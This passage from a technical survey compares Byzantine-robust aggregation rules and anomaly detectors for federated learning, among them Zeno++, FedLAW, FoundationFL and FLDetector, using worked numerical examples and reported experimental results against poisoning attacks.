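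In tests on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, Zeno was the only rule that avoided divergence when 12 clients sent gradients with the wrong sign. It computed each score from four images. However, the median and Krum have no guarantee against a majority of malicious clients, and a rule that measures the loss can easily detect reversed gradients. Xie and colleagues didn't test attackers who had adapted to Zeno.

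Zeno also worked when clients held different data, though more slowly. The analysis requires the reference loss to equal, on average, the loss over all the clients' data, and it assumes that the server knows the entire dataset. This assumption suits volunteer computing, where a coordinator hands out parts of its own data, but not federated learning.

Some servers update the model whenever a client reports, without waiting for the others. Such a server has no other updates to compare a new one with. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, adapted the method by comparing each client's gradient with a reference gradient $v$. The server recomputes $v$ only occasionally to save time. It rescales the client's gradient to the length of $v$ and estimates the fall in loss from the inner product of the two. With a step size $\eta$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the test for accepting a gradient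 at an angle $\theta$ to $v$ simplifies to

$$\cos\theta \ge \frac{\rho}{\eta} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\|v\|^2}.$$

Zeno++ is therefore similar to FLTrust, but it accepts or rejects each gradient instead of weighting it. Client 5's cosine is 0.25, so a threshold of 0.3 excludes its gradient, while a threshold of 0.2 admits it at full weight. The threshold falls as $v$ gets shorter. If $\varepsilon$ is positive and $v$ becomes short enough, the server accepts gradients in any direction, although rescaling keeps them short.

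The convergence theorem for Zeno++ covers non-convex losses and any number of Byzantine clients. It assumes that the reference data resemble the training data, and any mismatch adds to the error bound. It also requires $\rho$ to be at least a constant times $\sqrt{\eta}$. The best convergence rate in *Zeno++* uses a step size $\eta$ proportional to $1/T$ over $T$ updates, so $\rho/\eta$ grows with $T$. Eventually the required cosine exceeds 1 and no gradient can pass. Using a smaller constant in the bound on $\rho$ for longer runs avoids this but loses that convergence rate.

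### AFA and the reliability of clients

A server without trusted data can still use information from past rounds. AFA combines a test on the current round with an estimate of how reliable each client has been.

The server applies the cosine comparison described earlier, using the weighted average of this round's models as the global model. It uses the gap between the mean and median similarity to decide which end of the range is suspicious. Suppose the shared model is at (0, 0), so that each client's model equals its update, and client 5 sends (−9.0, −9.0) to reverse training. The average is then (−1.0, −1.0). The honest clients have similarities of about −1 and client 5 has +1. The mean (−0.59) is above the median (−0.99), which places the outlier at the top of the range, so the server discards client 5 even though its update points in exactly the same direction as the average.

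The test fails on the original attack. When client 5 sends (6.0, −4.0), the average is (2.0, 0.0):

| Client | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Client 5 has exactly the same similarity as client 2, so no cut-off can remove one and keep the other. The attacker has pulled the average towards itself, and cosine similarity ignores the length of its update.

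The reliability estimate sets a client's weight in later rounds. A simple estimate is the share of rounds in which the client passed the test, with a few imaginary rounds added so that the first results don't count too much. If the server adds three passes and three failures, a client that passes its first 50 rounds has an estimate of 53/56, or about 0.95. If it then attacks and fails ten rounds in a row, its estimate is still 53/66, or about 0.80.

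Such an estimate reacts slowly, and the on-off attack exploits this delay. Its accuracy also depends on the test. An attacker who passes every round builds up a good record, while an honest client with unusual data may fail repeatedly and lose influence over the model for the rest of training. The server must also recognise clients from one round to the next. An attacker who can register new clients can abandon a client that has a bad record and use a new one that has no record.

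### FoolsGold's assumption about honest clients

FoolsGold also uses past rounds. It adds up each client's updates and gives low weights to clients whose totals point in similar directions. It also assumes that honest clients differ from one another more than an attacker's fake clients do.

The five-client example violates this assumption. A simplified, single-round version gives each client a weight of 1 minus its highest cosine similarity to any other client. Clients 1 and 4 have a similarity of 0.999, so each gets a weight of about 0.001. Client 5 gets 0.62, which is 96% of the total weight, and the output is (5.8, −3.8), close to the attacker's update.

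More rounds make this worse if clients have identically distributed data, because the random differences between honest updates average out and their totals become even more alike. Heterogeneous data weakens most other rules but helps FoolsGold, because it gives honest clients lasting differences.

Against the mimic attack, FoolsGold would give low weights to both the copies and the honest client they copy. Attackers can avoid low weights by making their updates less alike, for example by adding a different harmless change to each. The penalty therefore works only if the attackers are careless or need to push in exactly the same direction.

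### Learning the weights along with the model

In FedLAW, the server treats the clients' weights as part of the training problem. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, minimise the weighted loss over both the model $w$ and the weights $p_i$:

$$\min_{w,\,p}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i L_i(w) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i = 1, \quad 0 \le p_i \le t, \quad \text{at most } s \text{ non-zero weights.}$$

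The cap $t$ prevents a few clients from dominating the aggregate, and the limit $s$ forces the server to exclude some clients. With $s = n - f$ and $t = 1/(n - f)$, the server must exclude exactly $f$ clients and weight the rest equally. A higher cap lets it weight the remaining clients unequally, which can help if excluding attackers leaves some classes under-represented.

Each training step takes two rounds of communication:

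1. Clients send their gradients $g_i$, and the server uses the current weights to compute a trial model.
2. Clients return their loss $\tilde{L}_i$ and gradient at the trial model. The server averages these new gradients with the current weights to get $\tilde{g}$.
3. The server computes a provisional weight for each client,
$$h_i = p_i + \beta\left(\alpha\,\langle g_i, \tilde{g} \rangle - \tilde{L}_i\right),$$
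where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the step sizes for the model and the weights.
4. It keeps the $s$ largest values, adjusts them to satisfy the constraints, and applies the original gradients with the new weights.

A client gains weight if its gradient agrees with the weighted average at the trial model, and loses weight if its loss is high. But the server relies on clients to report their own losses. A Byzantine client can avoid this penalty by reporting a loss of zero, while an honest hospital with difficult cases loses weight for reporting a high one. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Parsa and colleagues that the method improves fairness.

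The analysis does cover false losses, and it assumes that no Byzantine gradient is longer than the longest honest one. The proposed way to enforce this is clipping. The guarantee is loose. For 200 clients, 80 of them Byzantine, it allows a bias of more than $32H$, where $H^2$ bounds the spread of the honest clients' expected gradients. For the same numbers of clients, the trimmed mean has a proven κ of 36, which bounds its error at six times the square root of the honest spread.

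With 200 clients, 40% of them malicious, Parsa and colleagues report that FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attackers flipped labels and the data were moderately uneven. The best other rule, Bulyan, reached 62.2%, but its guarantee covers a far smaller share of attackers than 40%. When attackers reversed their gradients and the data were very uneven, FedLAW's lead was about 3 points.

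The weights usually settled within 20 rounds. This suits the fixed groups of hospitals or banks that FedLAW is meant for, but may help a client that starts attacking later. The theory requires $\beta$ to shrink towards zero, so the server responds less and less to new evidence. The server also has to choose $s$, which again means guessing how many clients are Byzantine.

### Estimating the probability that a client is honest

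Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, try to remove that guess. They start from a rule that does need $f$. Among all groups of $n - f$ updates, it finds the group with the smallest total squared distance from its own mean, and returns that mean. In the five-client example, the group is clients 1 to 4 and the output is (1.0, 1.0). They prove that this rule has a κ of at most

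$$4\left(1 + \frac{f}{n - 2f}\right),$$

which is two-thirds of the value proven for Krum. This exact rule would belong in the statistical class, but checking every group takes too long.

Their practical algorithm replaces the choice of a group with a probability $\pi_i$ that client $i$ is honest. It repeats three calculations until the results settle:

1. The centre is the average of the updates, weighted by $\pi_i$.
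2. The variance is the average squared distance from the centre, with the same weights.
3. The new probabilities are
$$\pi_i = \left(1 + \frac{\hat{\varepsilon}}{1 - \hat{\varepsilon}} \cdot \frac{1}{p(x_i)}\right)^{-1},$$
where $p(x_i)$ is the height of a bell curve at client $i$'s distance from the centre, and $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is 1 minus the average of the previous probabilities.

The server estimates the share of attackers, $\hat{\varepsilon}$, from the updates themselves. Each pass takes about as much computation as a plain average. The server starts again in every round, so attackers gain nothing by behaving well in earlier rounds.

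The published pseudo-code, however, starts with every $\pi_i$ equal to 1, which makes $\hat{\varepsilon}$ zero. The formula then returns 1 for every client, so the algorithm never moves from the plain mean. The method needs initial probabilities below 1, and the reported results suggest that the software used a different starting point or update.

Karakulev and colleagues ran tests on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, eight of them malicious. When the attackers reversed their updates and made them four times as long, the Bayesian rule and Multi-Krum both reached 88% accuracy, while the geometric median reached 74% to 78%. A backdoor succeeded on 8% of the marked images under the first two rules and on 96% under the geometric median. Multi-Krum, however, was given the exact number of attackers.

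The method still assumes an honest majority whose updates lie around a single centre. The exact rule drops client 5 whether it is an attacker or the hospital with rare patients. The tests covered only limited differences between clients, and none of the attacks was designed to defeat this rule. The bound on κ doesn't apply to the practical algorithm, because that algorithm solves a different, easier problem.

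### Adding updates made by the server

In FoundationFL, the method of Fang and colleagues, the server adds copies of one client's update to the updates it received, then applies an existing rule, either a trimmed mean or a median, to the enlarged set. If the copied update is honest, the Byzantine share of the set falls. For example, with 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine, adding 50 honest copies reduces the share from 20% to 13%.

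The server chooses which update to copy as follows:

1. For each parameter, it finds the largest and smallest value that any client sent. The largest values form one vector, and the smallest form another.
2. It gives each client a score equal to its distance from the nearer of these two vectors.
3. It copies the update with the highest score, because that update is furthest from both extremes.

Fang and colleagues write at one point that a high score suggests a malicious update, but their formula and algorithm both select the highest score.

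In the five-client example, the extreme vectors are (6.0, 1.1) and (0.8, −4.0). Client 5 matches the first vector in one parameter and the second vector in the other, so it is far from both. Clients 3 and 5 tie for the highest score, at 5.1. With two copies of the chosen update, the server would get:

| Update copied | Median | Trimmed mean, $f = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Client 3 (honest) | (1.0, 1.1) | (0.96, 1.02) |
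| Client 5 (Byzantine) | (1.2, 0.8) | (3.04, −1.02) |

Copying client 3 makes the trimmed mean slightly more accurate. Copying client 5 makes it less accurate than the plain mean, because there are now three Byzantine vectors and the rule drops only one value from each end. If client 3 had sent (0.8, 1.0) instead of (0.8, 1.1), client 5 would have won outright.

The more copies the server adds, the more damage it can do by copying a malicious update. In most of their experiments, Fang and colleagues add half as many copies as there are clients. If a quarter of the clients are Byzantine and the server copies a malicious update, malicious vectors make up half of the enlarged set, and even the median no longer protects against them.

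Their convergence proofs don't cover this risk because they assume that the server makes the synthetic updates from clean data with the same distribution as the clients' data. The algorithm has no such data and was proposed partly to avoid needing it.

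## How robust aggregation differs from anomaly detection

An aggregation rule returns a vector that should lie close to the mean of the honest updates, whereas an anomaly detector classifies each client or update as malicious or not. *FedRecover* (2022) describes detection as a binary classification problem, in which the server extracts features from a client's updates over one or more rounds and feeds them to a classifier.

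*Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues, 2022) draws much the same distinction. It describes robust aggregation as replacing the mean with an estimator that outliers affect less, and anomaly detection as identifying hostile clients and removing them from the aggregation. Unlike a median, a detector can also use information other than the updates, such as the IP addresses, user IDs and timestamps that Li and colleagues mention in their 2024 survey.

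### Distance errors and classification errors

Robust aggregation and anomaly detection have different measures of success, and neither measure determines the other. An aggregation rule is usually judged by how far its output lies from the mean of the honest clients' updates, and a detector by how many honest clients it flags (false positives) and how many Byzantine clients it misses (false negatives).

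In the five-client example, suppose the server flags client 5 and also, wrongly, client 2. The average of the other three updates is (0.93, 1.07), only 0.09 from the honest mean, although the server has flagged a quarter of the honest clients. If the server flags nobody, its only mistake is missing client 5, but the average is then 1.41 from the honest mean, and client 5 could have made that distance arbitrarily large. Had client 5 sent (1.0, 1.0), missing it would have caused no error in the average.

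False positives can do only limited damage to the average. If the server drops a share $a$ of the honest clients and their updates have spread $V$, the honest mean moves by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{a\,V}{1-a}}.$$

For client 2 this gives 0.11. If client 5 is the honest hospital with rare patients, the spread is 8.03 and the limit is 1.42, almost exactly the 1.41 that the server loses by flagging it. The loss from false negatives has no such limit unless the detector also guarantees that every update it accepts is close to the honest ones.

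A detector followed by an average is an aggregation rule, so it could in principle have a robustness coefficient κ. However, no finite κ exists if the detector has a fixed tolerance for ordinary differences between updates. When all honest clients send the same vector, the definition of κ allows no error, so the server must flag any update that differs from that vector. A slightly altered update would fall within the tolerance and shift the average.

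### Auror

Shen, Tople and Saxena (2016), in *AUROR*, built an early detector for collaborative deep learning. It sorts users into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering method:

1. Choose two starting centres.
2. Assign each user to the nearer centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of its group, and repeat until the groups stop changing.
4. Treat one group as suspicious and train without it.

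On the five example updates, k-means with clients 1 and 5 as the starting centres puts client 5 in its own group on the first pass. If most clients are honest, it is reasonable to suspect the smaller group.

Shen and colleagues report that accuracy on handwritten digits and traffic signs fell by only 3% when 30% of users were hostile. They also report a limit on the damage an attacker can do while evading detection.

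Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues warn that the clustering may fail on heterogeneous data. In the earlier example of 101 honest clients, 51 send −1 and 50 send +1. K-means separates the two groups perfectly, and a server that treats the smaller group as malicious would drop 50 honest clients.

### Detection by reconstruction error

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, trained a neural network to recognise normal updates. They call the method spectral anomaly detection because it compares updates in a low-dimensional space, but it learns the compression and does not compute a singular value decomposition. It works as follows:

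1. Before federated training starts, the server trains the same type of model on public data and saves the weights after each step.
2. It keeps a random sample of the parameters from each saved set of weights.
3. It trains a variational autoencoder on these shorter vectors. An encoder compresses each vector into a distribution over 100 numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from a draw from that distribution.
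4. In each federated round, the server passes every client's update through the autoencoder and measures the reconstruction error, which should be large for updates unlike those from normal training.
5. It excludes every client whose error is above that round's mean error, and averages the rest as in FedAvg.

Unless all the errors are equal, at least one client's error is always above the mean, so the server excludes honest clients even when nobody is attacking. Li, Cheng and colleagues found that this reduced accuracy very little on their data.

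A more serious problem is that one attacker can shield the others. Suppose 70 honest clients have an error of 1 and 30 attackers have an error of 10. The mean is 3.7, so the server excludes all the attackers. If one attacker raises its error to 10,000, the mean rises to about 104, and the other 29 pass because they fall below it. Li, Cheng and colleagues argue that attackers can't learn the threshold in advance, but this attack works without knowing it.

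In the tests, the server selected 100 clients per round, with 30 or 50 attackers for untargeted attacks and 20 or 30 for backdoor attacks. The table gives the detector's F1 score, which is 1 when it makes no errors and falls with both false positives and false negatives.

| Dataset | Added noise | Reversed signs | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
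| MNIST (digits) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The score doesn't show which type of error occurred. With 30 attackers, 0.87 could mean that the server caught all of them and wrongly excluded nine honest clients, or that it missed seven attackers and excluded no honest clients.

The reference data were also unusually good. Li, Cheng and colleagues trained the autoencoder on weights obtained from the test data of the same three datasets, which a real server would not have. They also assumed that attackers could see only an outdated version of the model.

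### FLDetector

*FLDetector* (2022) compares each client with its own past, so it needs no reference data. When the shared model moves from $w_{t-1}$ to $w_t$, an honest client's gradient should change in a predictable way:

$$\hat{g}_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + H^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}).$$

Here $H^t$ approximates the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes with the parameters. For a million parameters this matrix would have a trillion entries, so the server uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates the product from recent changes without building the matrix. In each round, the server then does the following:

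1. It predicts each client's update and measures the distance to the update the client actually sent.
2. It averages these distances over recent rounds to get a suspicion score. The version in *FedSECA* (2024) uses ten rounds.
3. It computes the gap statistic, which estimates how many groups the scores form.
4. If there is more than one group, it splits the clients in two with k-means and excludes those with the higher scores.

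The gap statistic is needed because k-means returns two groups even when all the clients are honest. The formula printed in *FedSECA* multiplies $H^t$ by the client's new update. This is presumably a mistake, because the prediction would then depend on the update it is supposed to check.

To illustrate what the test can detect, suppose a one-parameter model moves from 2.0 to 1.5 and the server uses $H = 1$. This value is exact when the loss is half the squared distance between the parameter and some preferred value.

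| Client | Last gradient | Predicted | Sent | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, prefers 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Byzantine, reverses its gradient and multiplies it by 4 | −8.0 | −8.5 | −6.0 | 2.5 |
| Byzantine, pretends to prefer 100 | −98.0 | −98.5 | −98.5 | 0.0 |
| Honest, prefers 0, loss three times as steep | 6.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |

The test detects the reversed gradient but not the attacker who consistently follows a false objective, even though that attacker sends by far the largest gradient. It also makes the second honest client look suspicious, because the server uses the same $H$ for every client. *FedRecover*, which predicts clients' updates to repair a poisoned model, found that a shared approximation was ineffective for that purpose.

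*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (September 2026) describes a detector that estimates a separate Hessian for each client and clusters the clients over a sliding window of rounds. In the example, this detector would clear the honest client with the steeper loss but still miss the consistent attacker.

FLDetector also works best if the same clients are malicious throughout. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that FLDetector cannot recognise the first malicious update from a client that has behaved well until then. That paper's detector, FLANDERS, treats the sequence of updates as a time series. With 20% malicious clients, it flagged every malicious client and no honest ones under all attacks but one.

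SafeFL, from *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), generates synthetic data on the server and evaluates each client's model by its loss on that data. According to the paper, earlier detectors often flag honest clients, especially when targeted and untargeted attacks occur together.

### Rules that discard updates without a verdict

The median is clearly an aggregation rule rather than an anomaly detector, because it excludes no client's update. Krum discards every update but one. If 90 of 100 clients are honest, it discards at least 89 honest updates, so as a detector it would have a false-positive rate of about 99%. This is not a flaw in Krum as an aggregation rule, because it only needs to select one good update.

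DnC is closer to anomaly detection because it tries to discard the malicious updates specifically. But the server uses its decision about which updates to discard only to compute that round's average, and doesn't hold it against any client in the next round.

FLTrust gives a client zero weight when the client's update points at least 90° away from the server's update. *FedUP* (2025) therefore lists it among detectors, while Zhang and colleagues call it a hybrid. Judged by its output, FLTrust is an aggregation rule, because it returns a vector and a client with zero weight in one round may have full weight in the next.

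The same score can serve both purposes. A year before their variational detector, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*, used an ordinary autoencoder to give client $i$ the anomaly score

$$a_i = \frac{1 + e_i}{1 + \min_j e_j},$$

where $e_i$ is its reconstruction error. In the soft version, the client's weight is proportional to $m_i\,a_i^{-L}$, with $m_i$ its number of training examples. In the hard version, the server excludes clients whose score is above the average and gives the others their usual weight.

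With $L = 0$, the soft version is the plain weighted average. As $L$ grows, almost all the weight goes to the client with the smallest error. Li, Cheng and colleagues used $L = 2$ in tests with 20 clients per round, 30% of them abnormal, and both versions beat Krum, the trimmed mean and the geometric median.

A client's influence is therefore a matter of degree, and no particular weight marks the start of exclusion. Anomaly detection gives a verdict on a client, which the server can act on outside the current average. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019) list some of these actions, such as reporting abnormal clients, withholding the model from them and refusing them rewards. A median gives no basis for any of these actions. AFA lies between the two approaches because it carries reliability estimates from round to round but uses them mainly to set weights.

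### The claim that detection is more robust

Zhang and colleagues write in their survey that detection is more robust than robust aggregation because it is compatible with most federated optimisation algorithms. This compatibility is a practical advantage, but it doesn't show that detectors withstand more attacks. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that detection needs extra computation or public data.

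Li, Cheng and colleagues make a better argument in their 2020 paper, which shows that, for a linear model, the expected damage in one step is proportional to the attackers' share of the total weight multiplied by a term that depends on how much they distort their updates. The server controls only the weight, so it should set the attackers' weight to zero. Attackers must then either attack weakly or risk detection. However, the analysis covers only one step, and small distortions in the same direction can accumulate over many rounds.

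Their experiments partly support the claim. The detector had the highest accuracy in every untargeted test. The geometric median withstood added noise but failed against reversed signs, and Krum lost accuracy because the clients' data differed. But half of these tests had 50 attackers among 100 clients, a proportion at which neither rule has a guarantee, and the rules were used without client momentum or pre-aggregation. Krum also resisted the backdoor attack.

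Later evidence is less favourable to detection. Zhang and colleagues mark FLDetector as robust to heterogeneous data, but *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that it often failed to identify malicious clients on such data. The same experiments did not favour robust aggregation either, since many attacks also succeeded against it.

Detectors also share several limits with statistical rules. *FedUP* notes that detectors become ineffective when most clients are malicious, because they rely on an honest majority as the standard of normal behaviour. This is less true of detectors with reference data. *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (Raza, Li and colleagues, 2022) adds that various detectors need the number of attackers as an input, work only on IID data or require heavy computation.

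Robust aggregation has stronger theoretical support than anomaly detection, because the best statistical rules have error bounds that hold for any attack. Li, Cheng and colleagues say that their 2020 detection method converges like FedAvg, but this is true only if the method removes every harmful update. In 2019, they argued that convergence follows because the weights add up to one, but the weights in a plain average also add up to one, and a single client can ruin that average. Researchers have only measured these detectors' success rates against the attacks they tried, so the claim that the detectors are more robust than aggregation rules remains unproven.

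### Wrongly excluded clients

Shirvani, Ghasemshirazi and Beigzadeh (2024), in *Federated Learning*, write that hostile clients are nearly impossible to distinguish from unusual but valuable ones when data is non-IID. Honest clients with some low-quality data can also be mistaken for hostile ones, so *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (2022) classes them as unreliable rather than malicious.

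A detector's mistakes matter much more if exclusion is permanent. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of honest clients in each round, independently of earlier rounds, and the server never readmits them. After 50 rounds, about 92% of the honest clients have been excluded. In practice, errors are correlated across rounds because the detector tends to flag the same unusual clients, so a hospital with rare types of patients is likely to be excluded first. Averaging scores over several rounds reduces random mistakes but not those caused by lasting differences in clients' data.

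*Anomalous Client Detection in Federated Learning* (Thakur, Guzzo and Fortino, 2024) excludes clients permanently. It uses the anomaly score from the 2019 paper but replaces the reconstruction error with the client's loss on its own data, which a Byzantine client could misreport. It suggests the mean or median score as the threshold for exclusion. If the server recomputes the median in each round and removes every client above it, it goes from ten clients to five, then three, two and one within four rounds.

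The test used ten clients on MNIST, two of them with altered weights, and was too small to be conclusive. On non-IID data, accuracy after ten rounds was 98.0%, compared with 92.3% for plain averaging.

### Accountability

A server that reports clients or withholds payment needs a very low false-positive rate, particularly if attackers are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 clients are malicious, and a detector flags all ten along with 5% of the honest ones. About 50 of the roughly 60 flagged clients are then honest. Dropping those 50 from one average may do little harm, but penalising them would be unjust.

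The server can also investigate after training, when it has more evidence. FLForensics, the method in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, starts from an input that the poisoned model misclassifies and traces the clients responsible. On CIFAR-10 it flagged no honest clients as malicious under any of the attacks tested, while a simpler version that used only the misclassified input flagged at least eight. Tracing happens too late to protect the first model, and it requires the server to store information from training.

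### Privacy and combined defences

Auror, the variational autoencoder and FLDetector all require access to each client's update, and FLDetector must also be able to link updates from the same client. Secure aggregation hides this information. In their 2019 paper, Li, Cheng and colleagues say that their approach also applies to masked updates, but they demonstrate it only on unencrypted ones. Raj P V and colleagues note that a hostile server can inspect updates when there is no secure aggregation, so clients who accept detection must trust the server with more information. RFA does not require this extra trust because it needs only weighted sums.

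A server that can see the updates can run a detector before applying a robust rule. The table shows how the detector's decisions change the lower bound on κ for that rule when 20 of 100 clients are Byzantine.

| Clients the detector removes | Clients left | Byzantine clients left | Lower bound on κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 0.33 |
| 15 Byzantine | 85 | 5 | 0.07 |
| 15 Byzantine, 10 honest | 75 | 5 | 0.08 |
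| 30 honest | 70 | 20 | 0.67 |

A good detector makes robust aggregation much easier, even with some false positives, while a bad one makes it harder. These values of κ measure error relative to the remaining honest clients, so they don't include the effect of removing other honest clients.

The robust rule also protects the model while the detector is still collecting evidence. FLDetector needs several rounds, and excluding an attacker afterwards doesn't undo the damage from its earlier updates. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* says the server should ideally retrain from scratch with the remaining clients, but this can take a lot of resources.

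Attackers may also sacrifice some of their clients to protect the rest. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes colluding attackers who upload decoy models to mislead the server while other groups continue the attack. If the detector removes only the decoys, a robust rule can still limit the influence of the remaining attackers, provided there are few enough of them.

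## How the classes compare in experiments

Recent experiments show little sign that a rule's class predicts its performance, or that rules in the same class do well or badly under the same attacks. The type of attack, the heterogeneity of the clients' data and the server's guess for $f$ all affect accuracy at least as much as the class does.

### Each statistical rule has its own worst attack

Fang and colleagues tested FoundationFL on six datasets. They used 100 clients for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 20 to 40 for the others. A fifth of the clients were malicious. The table gives test errors on MNIST, where half the images of each digit went to one group of clients.

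| Rule | No attack | Random noise | Wrong labels | Aimed at trimmed mean and median | Aimed at Krum | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 5% | 90% | 7% | 32% | 10% | 90% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 6% | 6% | 27% | 8% | 19% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 5% | 16% | 9% | 23% | 17% | 19% |
| Krum | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 11% |
| FoolsGold | 9% | 9% | 12% | 37% | 12% | 25% |
| GAS with trimmed mean | 5% | 11% | 5% | 29% | 7% | 10% |
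| FoundationFL with trimmed mean | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Krum, the median and the trimmed mean are all statistical rules, but they have different weaknesses. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, Krum's error stayed near 10% except under the attack designed against it, which made the model no better than random guessing. Without that attack, Krum would have had the lowest worst-case error of the three.

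FoundationFL's results look perfect partly because none of the attacks in the table targets it. The server can copy a malicious update, as in the five-client example, and an attacker could try to make it do so. In the test, attackers know the aggregation rule and all the clients' updates, but not the copies that the server adds.

The trimmed mean and median were much less robust on CIFAR-10, a harder dataset, than on MNIST. When each client held only four of the ten MNIST digits, the attack aimed at these rules raised their errors to 42% and 58%, respectively. On CIFAR-10, with a larger network, the errors were 79% and 84%. Two backdoor attacks succeeded on 2% of targeted examples under either rule on MNIST, but on 84% to 99% on CIFAR-10.

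### Large faults and subtle attacks

*FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) compared rules on CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous data and ten clients, three of them Byzantine. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs. The subtle attack is a version of LIE that adds a small shift within the normal variation of the updates.

| Rule | Subtle shift | Reversed updates | Large noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 68.1% | 55.1% | 9.4% |
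| Coordinate-wise median | 49.2% | 46.9% | 71.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.0% | 47.2% | 9.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 38.7% | 55.2% | 72.6% |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 60.9% | 60.2% | 72.6% |
| FedTether | 68.5% | 60.0% | 72.4% |

All the rules except the plain mean are statistical, but accuracy among them ranges from 10% to 73% under large noise. The trimmed mean's failure is odd, because if it drops three values from each end, every value it averages lies within the range of the honest values, however large the noise. The result suggests that it dropped fewer than three, so the failure probably reflects a badly chosen setting rather than a weakness of the rule.

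FedTether, Al-Masri's own rule, measures each update's squared distance from the coordinate-wise median. It scores each update by comparing this distance with the median and typical variation of all the distances. Updates that score 3 or less keep their normal weight in the server's average, and the weight falls exponentially for higher scores. If no score exceeds 3, the result is exactly the plain average, so Al-Masri describes the rule as having no downside when there is no attack.

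That holds only if no honest client is an outlier. In the five-client example, client 5 has a score of about 840 and a weight of practically zero. The output is (1.0, 1.0), which is right if client 5 is malicious and wrong by 1.4 if it is the hospital with rare patients. To keep its full weight, client 5 would have to send an update within about 0.5 of the median.

FedTether clearly beats the geometric median only under the subtle attack, and the two are practically tied under the others. The attackers in that test acted separately and did not adapt to the aggregation rule. Al-Masri leaves to future work attackers who coordinate to shift the median.

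A larger test with 50 clients, 15 of them Byzantine, used the same subtle attack and sampled 20 clients per round. The plain mean reached 61.2%, FedTether 60.1%, the trimmed mean 51.0%, the median 44.4% and Multi-Krum 22.5%. Multi-Krum scored lowest even though Al-Masri's experiments supplied it with the true number of attackers.

### Scoring a rule by its worst attack

The ranking changes with the attack, so an average over attacks would depend on which attacks the researcher included. González and colleagues therefore give each rule in ByzFL a single worst-case score. The software records the highest test accuracy the model reaches during training under each attack, and the score is the lowest of these.

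In one example, ten honest clients with very heterogeneous data train alongside two Byzantine clients. The server applies clipping and nearest-neighbour mixing before a trimmed mean. This combination does well under a version of the LIE attack but loses accuracy under two other attacks, so testing it against LIE alone would have been misleading.

ByzFL also includes attacks that adjust their strength to the aggregation rule. In each round, the software tries a range of strengths and uses the one that moves the rule's output furthest from the mean of the honest updates. This makes comparisons fairer, because a fixed strength may exploit one rule's weakness but miss another's.

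The score still covers only the attacks that the user chooses, as the Krum column in the MNIST table illustrates. It also uses the highest accuracy reached during training. A model that reaches 80% and then collapses to 10% scores 80% for that attack, although a server without a trusted test set could not detect the peak and stop there.

### The 2023 baseline

In an earlier study, *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) compared eight robust rules under the same conditions. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 20 clients, five of them Byzantine, and five types of attack, one of them at two strengths. The table shows each rule's CIFAR-10 accuracy when each client took 50 local steps per round, including its lowest accuracy under any attack.

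| Rule | IID, no attack | IID, worst attack | Non-IID, no attack | Non-IID, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 80.2% | 10.0% | 63.4% | 10.0% |
| Krum | 72.0% | 54.5% | 27.1% | 10.0% |
| Geometric median | 72.9% | 10.0% | 28.0% | 10.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.7% | 65.0% | 57.6% | 17.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.8% | 61.1% | 63.0% | 18.6% |
| Centred clipping | 80.0% | 10.0% | 63.4% | 10.0% |
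| ClippedClustering | 79.7% | 63.1% | 62.5% | 24.3% |

ClippedClustering, proposed in the same study, shortens long updates, groups the updates by direction and averages the largest group. It fits none of the three classes, but its worst accuracy on IID data lies between those of two statistical rules, the median and the trimmed mean. On heterogeneous data, every rule in the table fell below 25% accuracy under at least one attack.

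Some of these figures reflect the set-up more than the rule. On IID data, the geometric median scored 10.0% only when attackers reversed their gradients. A weighted version of the same rule reached 71.4% under that attack, so the low figure may come from a single failed run. In one of the MNIST tests, centred clipping scored within 0.01 percentage points of the plain mean without an attack and under four of the attacks. Its clipping radius was probably much larger than ordinary updates, which would also let through unusually large updates from attackers.

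How clients trained mattered as much as the aggregation rule. When clients sent a single gradient per round on IID CIFAR-10 data, the LIE attack reduced the accuracy of the plain mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean to 10%. With 50 local steps, all four kept at least 75% accuracy. Li, Ngai and Voigt suggest that taking several steps reduces the variance of the honest updates, which makes this attack's malicious updates harder to disguise.

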